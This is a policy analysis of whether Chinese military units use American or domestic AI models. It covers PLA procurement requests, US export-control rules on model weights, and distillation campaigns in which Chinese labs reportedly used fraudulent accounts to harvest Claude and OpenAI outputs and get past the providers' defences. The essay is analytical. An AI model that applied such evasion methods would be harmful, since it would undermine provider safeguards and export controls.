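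Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge once a model is public (RSIS, 2025). The terms may still discourage a Chinese university that values its American partners or a company that wants to sell abroad.

Meta's ban on military use probably restricted the American armed forces more than the Chinese ones, because American defence contractors and government lawyers take licences seriously. That lasted until days after the Reuters report, when Meta opened Llama to American national-security agencies. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that such uses would help make American open models the global standard, and that Chinese models would take their place if the United States failed to act.

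### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests, partly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. A November 2026 report by two committees of the House of Representatives cited several requests that name AI models (summarised in Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills*, 2026). McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe others in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). In the table, the 2024 and 2026 requests come from the House report and the 2025 requests come from McFaul and Bresnick.

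| Date of request | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models that staff could adapt on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and other large models | A cyber training range for a unit in Anhui Province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on radar and infrared signatures |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | A system for translation, document drafting, and analysis of flight paths and images |
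| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system |
| May 2026 | Four Chinese model families | Models on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range |

The October 2024 request shows that the PLA was seeking Chinese models before Reuters published its story about Llama. The unit wanted Zhipu's GLM for office work. The PLA's interest in domestic models therefore began before the best-known Chinese releases, such as DeepSeek's V3, and before American officials had seriously tried to restrict open weights.

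The unit behind the May 2026 request could not have used a hosted model, whether American or Chinese, because its network had no internet access.

A cyber range is a set of computers on which staff can practise attacking and defending networks without touching real ones. The July 2026 request was for a model that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Both phrases had appeared in the Anhui request sixteen months earlier. Perhaps one unit copied another's specification, or the first purchase fell through and the PLA tried again. The two notices are good evidence of a lasting interest in AI for hacking, but they don't show that two such ranges exist.

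McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles and for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack". Both are much more ambitious than office work and would be harder for a supplier to deliver.

A model with a Chinese name can be built on an American one. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the request of May 2025 was probably DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama. If so, a PLA laboratory was still asking for Llama's weights, as modified by a Chinese company. It could easily have avoided them, since the same request named Qwen-32B, and DeepSeek had also published a version of R1 built on a Qwen model of that size.

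### How strong the procurement evidence is

A request shows only that a unit wanted something and had permission to ask for it, not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that soldiers used it. The largest study of these requests, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024, covering every kind of AI, including image recognition and autonomous vehicles as well as language models. Most of the requests it reviewed on command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. It found none for a major weapons system.

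Probasco and colleagues could use only public documents, so their study would miss any more advanced systems the PLA bought in secret. The original documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual requests because the documents are sensitive, so readers have to trust its descriptions. The researchers checked the machine translations against the Chinese text and offer to answer questions about sources.

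A contract award is stronger evidence than a request, because it means the PLA has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related award notices over the same two years and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were the leading suppliers.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei's processors. The procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so requests for DeepSeek were a tiny share of the PLA's purchases.

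Reuters found a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, according to BusinessWorld. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown researchers had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025) version of the story. The Reuters and Jamestown findings are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication. CSET's study of requests and the later article are not fully independent either, because McFaul and Bresnick worked on both. The number of publications makes the evidence look broader than it is, although their findings agree.

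There is less evidence of actual use. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said publicly in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau also report that some military pilot projects had begun, but they describe adoption as "nascent". The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and was "likely" using them for intelligence work. McFaul and Bresnick go further and write that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese models, but most of the documents they describe are requests. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

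Papers by PLA researchers are a poor guide to the models' performance. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite says DeepSeek is small enough for drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, which is more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Only DeepSeek's much smaller models could plausibly run on a drone. Experts at a PLA artillery academy recommend V3 for small vehicles because they consider it more compact than R1, but R1 was trained from V3's weights and is the same size.

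Some PLA authors are more careful, warning that DeepSeek models sometimes produce unstable recommendations, such as overly aggressive target assignments, and that tests have used too few cases to be reliable. Others worry about data leaks and about officers relying on decisions they cannot explain. These warnings are a reason to doubt that the PLA will move quickly from buying a model to trusting it in combat.

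There is good evidence that the PLA wants Chinese language models for many purposes and is paying companies to build tools with them. It is probably using some for routine office, engineering and intelligence work. Nobody outside the PLA has shown that any model, American or Chinese, has made its forces more effective.

### What the switch means for American restrictions

If the American government had stopped Meta in February 2023 from releasing any Llama weights, and none had leaked, ChatBIT's developers would have needed another base model. The Chinese start-up Baichuan published a 13-billion-parameter model, trained on Chinese and English text, that July. If Baichuan had kept to the same schedule, the ban would have delayed ChatBIT by about five months at most. Its developers did not publish their paper until 2024, by which time they could also have used the larger Yi-34B.

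A ban on Llama might also have delayed Baichuan, because its developers borrowed from Llama's design, as 01.AI did for Yi-34B. But a ban on the weights alone would have left both companies free to copy the design from Meta's paper. The delay to ChatBIT might have exceeded five months if Chinese developers had needed the weights for their own experiments, but ChatBIT was a question-answering tool of unproven military value.

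The PLA now has much better alternatives at home. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes a series of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year that began with Zhipu's GLM-5, which works with Huawei's chips and scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. The developers released the weights of these models under permissive licences, so the PLA could use them without breaking a foreign company's terms. Even if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the PLA could ask the companies for them directly.

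Chinese models appeal to the PLA for reasons besides quality. Chinese policy favours domestic technology, and an army has good reason to fear flaws or hidden behaviour in a model from its main rival. Cheung and Lau write that Chinese officials and experts present DeepSeek as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning control over one's own AI. Many PLA units might therefore choose a Chinese model even when an American one scored slightly higher. A ban on a model such as Amazon's Ergo would then achieve less.

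PLA units openly ask for Nvidia chips that American law forbids them to buy, so reluctance to advertise the use of American products cannot fully explain why their public notices name Chinese models. However, a research team can download Llama without buying anything, which would leave no procurement record. The notices are therefore better evidence of what the PLA wants in its official systems than of what its researchers try out.

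The PLA may still benefit indirectly from an American release if a Chinese company learns from it and the PLA then adopts that company's next model. DeepSeek's Llama-based model shows that this can happen.

McFaul and Bresnick instead argue from the tenders that limiting Chinese commercial laboratories' access to American chips would slow both the laboratories and the PLA, which relies on their models. Their evidence supports limiting chips better than it supports banning open weights, because DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and the PLA keeps asking for such chips itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its 2026 annual report that China still had a significant shortage of computing power, mainly because of export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

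Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models, which a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

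## American rules on model weights, 2024 and 2025

Meta's licence could not keep Llama away from the PLA, so an effective restriction would have had to come from the US government. The Commerce Department considered restricting published weights in July 2024 and again in January 2025, and decided against it both times. In January 2025 it put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but companies could still publish open models of any size. The Trump administration abandoned those controls in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

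### NTIA's marginal-risk test

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, asked the Commerce Department for advice on models with widely available weights. The job went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

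- It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

NTIA looked only at future releases because nobody can take back weights that are already public. Llama 3.1 405B had been released by the time the report appeared, so a restriction could have applied only to its successors, and would have had to be justified by what they could do that Llama 3.1 405B could not.

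This test works better for criminals and hobbyists than for a rival state, because it compares an open model with closed models, older technology and existing downloads, while a foreign government may also have good unpublished models. NTIA acknowledged this problem, writing that the trade-off between using open models and relying on domestic research was uncertain and would depend on the country.

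### What NTIA said about foreign rivals

NTIA took the danger from rival states seriously. It judged that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad, so developers in hostile countries might use them instead of paying to train their own. Those countries could then spend the savings on training staff or on other technologies. Their engineers could also study the models' design. NTIA noted that leading laboratories had already matched Llama 2 by building on its architecture and training process.

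The agency also warned that published weights could undercut American controls on AI chips, because a country without enough chips to train a model could download one. It listed possible military uses that an American developer would not know about, including recognising targets, jamming signals and coordinating drone swarms.

But NTIA also expected strategic benefits from open release. If good American models were free, developing countries might build on them and rely less on models from hostile states. Several allies, including France and South Korea, supported open models, and NTIA thought that doing the same would strengthen US relations with them.

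NTIA concluded that nobody knew how much open weights added to foreign military research. It pointed out that OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, which suggests that adversaries sometimes choose closed models when they could download an open one. OpenAI could disrupt those hackers, which Meta could not have done to anyone running Llama.

The agency's comparison between American and foreign models was out of date within five months, once DeepSeek had published V3.

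### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds that officials would develop, and restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. Its fact sheet described this approach as monitoring without mandating restrictions (NTIA, 2024).

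The NTIA report found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than a person could find on the internet. It called the extra risk from cyberattacks unclear. Both findings apply to the models of 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute's defence of open models. An open model with that ability would be a much stronger case for restriction than any evidence NTIA had.

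NTIA wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match a new ability in a leading closed model. It expected this to take months or years. If the lag is a year, officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. CAISI has since estimated how far several Chinese open models trail American ones.

This warning system depends on someone testing closed models early and acting on the results. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. The policy was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it left the government no way to stop a dangerous release that came sooner than expected.

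### Export controls on closed weights

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. It gives each type of controlled item an export control classification number, or ECCN.

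In its last days, the Biden administration created an export control classification number for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The classification was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which also extended chip controls to the whole world.

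A company needed a licence to export such weights. The bureau would normally approve exports to eighteen allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse exports to other countries. Companies with headquarters in those places or in the United States could store weights in many other countries without a licence if they met security requirements. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American controls. Formally, that included a large Chinese model trained on Nvidia hardware, though it is hard to see how the bureau could have enforced this inside China.

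The bureau put no new limits on hosted access, so foreign customers could still send questions to a controlled model. The rule was therefore mainly a defence against someone copying the weights from a data centre abroad. The bureau considered weights worth protecting because a rival that knew a model's architecture would still need thousands of advanced chips to produce its own weights. A rival with a stolen copy could also remove the safeguards more easily.

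### Where Llama 3.1 fell

The bureau chose 10²⁶ operations because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for ability. Models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so it thought controlling them would be pointless. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

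Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38% of the threshold amount of computation. To reach the threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The rule did not cover Llama, both because its training used too little computation and because Meta had published the weights. Even if Meta had kept the weights closed, it could have sent them abroad without the licence this rule required for larger training runs.

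| Model | Training compute | Share of threshold | Weights published | Licence under ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38% | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3% | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical closed model | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200% | No | Yes, unless an open model was as good |
| Hypothetical open model | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 200% | Yes | No |

Training compute is a better proxy for a model's ability when developers are equally efficient. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matches Llama in ability, but a threshold low enough to cover Llama, such as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would still have been nine times the compute used to train V3. The bureau acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

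### How open models moved the threshold

The threshold could rise as open models improved. In effect, the rule set it at:

the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one

If a company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a competitor would not need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy would advise on which models qualified, based on average scores on widely used benchmarks.

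The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. This amounts to asking whether a rival has a substitute, and it generally makes sense. But a closed model with special training in biology might score below the best open model overall and still be much more useful to a weapons programme.

Under the rule, the best published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a better one. If the rule had still been in force in December 2026, every American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have been exempt from the licence requirement. The controls would still have covered Claude Fable 5.2, assuming Anthropic used enough compute to train it.

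Developers could also train published models further without bringing them under the controls. They could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The first limit is about six times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, enough to change a model considerably.

### The reasons for exempting open weights, and the rule's withdrawal

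The bureau gave several reasons for not restricting open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, whose developers used more compute and had private methods that used it more efficiently. The bureau also decided that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. For example, small companies had used open models to build translation software, and independent researchers used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks.

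Politics probably mattered too. A Just Security article that opposes export controls on open models cites the backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047 as an example of why policymakers avoided the subject. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, and supporters of open release campaigned hard against it in 2024.

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Those objections concerned chips more than weights, but the decision also covered ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. Companies never had to apply for a licence under that control, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

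### Why export law handles published weights poorly

American export regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The exclusion lets scientists publish papers and programmers share code without asking permission, and it makes sense for information that foreigners already have. It also means an AI company can remove its own model from export controls by publishing the weights.

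Export law works best when an official can examine a particular shipment to a particular buyer. According to another article in Just Security, regulators designed export law for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A company that posts weights online does not know who will download them. It could block Chinese internet addresses, but someone elsewhere could download the model and pass it on.

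Removing a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and some releases never depended on such a site. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

Any serious control therefore has to apply before publication, but the First Amendment makes it especially hard for the American government to require permission to publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case set no binding precedent.

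Courts might treat weights differently from the code in Bernstein's case. Programmers write source code and read it to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These could include clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, which would also make it harder for officials to delay a release on a vague suspicion.

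### Which control points remain

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For a closed model, the developer's own service can be a chokepoint. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

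The order came as a private letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The episode shows that the government can quickly cut off a closed model, even on uncertain legal grounds, but it could not have done the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro or Llama.

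The government has fewer ways to control open models than closed ones. It could restrict American developers before they release a model, or American sites that host the files. It could also restrict the chips and cloud services that people need to run the models. NTIA noted that users of very large models tend to rely on commercial data centres, which are easier to find than a copy on a laptop. The government could not stop a Chinese ministry from running a released model in its own data centre, unless chip controls had kept the ministry from building one.

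In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on releasing open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Officials would have to choose which models to cover, based on compute or tests of dangerous abilities, and decide whether sharing weights with a few hundred vetted researchers counted as publication.

Modified versions would be especially hard for a ban to handle. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how proposed bans on Chinese models would treat one that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban on American releases would face a similar problem. If a California start-up improved Kimi, a Chinese model, and wanted to publish the result, the government could stop it, but China would still have the original and could often make similar improvements itself.

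### Whether the exemption made sense

The best argument for the Diffusion rule's approach is that it tried to withhold only what a rival could not already download. Someone who steals closed weights gains a capability that few others have, without any benefit to the public. An open release also helps rivals, but it helps universities, small companies and people who defend computer networks too. No known open model had been trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, so requiring a licence for open weights would have started a constitutional fight without stopping any release that existed at the time.

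The best argument against the rule's exemption for published weights is the Bureau of Industry and Security's own reason for refusing most licences to export unpublished ones. The bureau said that even one diversion could pose extreme risks and that nobody could easily stop the weights from spreading afterwards, but publication makes them available to everyone at once. Under the rule, an American company might have needed permission to store a model in a guarded data centre in India, yet it could have put the same model online for anyone in Beijing to download.

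The bureau relied on companies' commercial interest in keeping their best models closed. That was a safe assumption for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold access to their models, but a less safe one for Meta, which did not. The bureau promised to keep monitoring open models, but it did not require developers to notify it before publishing one above the threshold.

The exemption was defensible for the models available in January 2025 but poorly designed for later ones. A duty to notify the government before publishing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have affected no known open model, given officials time to test the next generation, and restricted speech less than a licence. The first Just Security article makes a related proposal to choose how to release each model according to its risks. Tech Policy Press also published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible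 idea but their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

These measures could prevent some dangerous releases, but they would slow China only if it had no equivalent model. R Street asks whether limiting access to one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The Diffusion rule would not have delayed China's access to Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3. It might have made later closed models harder to steal, but only from data centres abroad. It did little to prevent theft from a developer's own network in the United States, and nothing to stop a rival from training on a hosted model's answers.

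## How closed models reach a rival through distillation and theft

A developer that keeps its weights private still sells the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic, which has never published Claude's weights, says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's reply) between May and July 2026. If a rival can rebuild much of a closed model through distillation, or steal its weights, then a ban on publishing weights delays the rival less than it appears to. Distillation has probably shortened China's lag by a few months, although most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights.

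### What a student model learns

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the replies and trains the student to predict each reply token by token. For one reply, the student's error is:

error = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's reply, given the question and the reply so far)

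Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. Training reduces this sum just as it does with ordinary internet text, so distillation needs no special software.

Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher model itself, so the developer cannot run or alter it as it could with downloaded weights. The developer also needs a good base model of its own before training on the teacher's answers is of much use. The student learns mainly what the developer's questions bring out, although this limit seems to apply more to facts than to reasoning. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its own experiments produced students that gained ability in biology or hacking from exchanges that contained little about either subject.

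The best training material for distillation is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The reasoning for a mathematics problem shows how to split the problem up and check each step, which the answer alone does not. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts "the most valuable kind of data" for distillation. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of the reasoning and encrypts the original.

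Chinese developers also used Claude for more than copying its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research model architectures. Any customer with access to a strong coding model can get this sort of help, so withholding weights does not prevent it.

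### Why distillation saves computing power

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into attempts that fail. A student model can skip most of that search because its teacher has already done it. This saving has grown as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

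The same article describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. This was legitimate distillation because DeepSeek owned the teacher model. The experiment gives a sense of how much data is enough to make a difference.

Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1,500 GPU-hours for one pass, by the usual rule for training compute. That is roughly 1% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $200,000, which is more than the cost of training on them and about two-thirds of the $294,000 that R1's training would have cost at rental prices.

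Using distillation to build a model like R1 would have saved a Chinese developer little money, but the developer would have needed fewer chips, because the teacher model's owner does the computing that produces the answers. That suits a country with plenty of money and too few chips, and it partly undoes American export controls. Distillation does not reduce the computing needed for the base model, which took far more than R1's own training did.

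A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. The student's error is smallest when it gives every token the same probability as the teacher does, so perfect training would produce a model that only matches the teacher. A developer can go further by discarding the teacher's wrong answers, combining several teachers, or training the student with reinforcement learning afterward. Those steps require some of the computation that distillation was meant to avoid.

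Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation. According to a Chinese blog's paraphrase, reported in the Hindustan Times, he thought a company could keep closing the gap with the frontier through distillation but would struggle to get past it that way. He also admitted that ByteDance was falling behind because it did not use distillation.

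### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It also said DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated ways to get round OpenAI's defences. The News reports that OpenAI had traced some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

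On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller that already has access can therefore start copying a new closed model almost as soon as it is released.

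In April the White House repeated the accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who wrote that foreign actors, including China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, he warned that these campaigns could yield products that appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is a narrower claim than saying the copies are as good as the originals.

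Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger counts for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
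| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The seventh company was SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, probably to collect such transcripts.

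Adding these counts to the one Anthropic gave lawmakers in June could count some exchanges twice. The June count was 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and most of that period falls within the three months covered by the September count.

The House committees reached the strongest conclusion in November. The third finding of their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees also say that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Their foreword uses "stolen intelligence" to mean harvested outputs, not stolen weights.

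### How reliable the counts are

Nearly all of these numbers come from the accusing companies' own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, says in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the numbers are the providers' allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account data, which in some cases matched particular researchers, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings.

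Anthropic and OpenAI also have interests at stake. Chinese models compete with theirs at much lower prices, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions. Anthropic argued for them in its February announcement, saying that people who don't know about the distillation wrongly take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed. But its defences are costing it money, possibly about 5% to 7% of its revenue according to the Hindustan Times article, which would be a large sacrifice if the problem were mostly invented for lobbying.

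Even if the counts are accurate, they overstate how much the accused companies used for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have been used only to answer customers. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. An agent may also make dozens of requests to finish one programming task, so a million exchanges can represent far fewer than a million useful examples.

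The relayed requests are more directly relevant to military access than distillation is. Anthropic judges that one Moonshot customer was probably affiliated with the PLA. That person asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one individual, and the request went to Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, a Chinese military user got help from a closed American model without having its weights or an account with Anthropic, and without knowing they were using it.

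American security agencies have supported the companies, but parts of their account have problems. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development and says the Chinese government probably knew of it.

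The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates but not to the original V3 or R1. The agencies call the low training cost of the original models misleading, partly because it omits the cost of distilled data.

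The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence allows such use. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign that month mentions only its Opus models. These problems suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, though they don't disprove the general charge. The House committees relied on the advisory in their own investigation, so their finding does not independently confirm it.

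### The replies from China

The Chinese government has rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Zhipu also did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Anthropic named it again in October.

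In the peer-reviewed account of R1, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to train V3, the model underlying R1, contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such material. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute nevertheless told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, citing a DeepSeek paper that describes its use of external data. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible for a model trained on text from the open internet in 2024, but it does not address the later charge that the company sent millions of requests to Claude.

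Some of the complaints also apply to American practice. Tom's Hardware, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so the start-up did not need false accounts, but it too saved effort by training on a competitor's output.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

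Request counts show how much material a company collected, but not how much that material improved its models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the material, which only the Chinese developers can do. SCSP recognises that Chinese engineering has produced real gains, and says that people cannot use benchmark scores to tell these gains from those made through distillation.

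The timing gives some reason to doubt the House committees' wording. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The gap widened to about 9 points by November 2025. American agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024. If they did not begin much earlier, they had little time to affect the models that had narrowed the gap by January 2025. Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers before anyone was watching for it, but those answers were not the source of DeepSeek-V3's efficient design and chip-level engineering.

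China also has a lot of talent to draw on. According to the Hindustan Times article, more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the main global AI conference, are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in the United States.

Researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, quoted in the article, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which would mean distillation saves China slightly less than three to six months. This is the most useful estimate, but it is one expert's judgment rather than a measurement. It is compatible with the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. It also fits ByteDance's experience, though other things may have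 slowed ByteDance as well.

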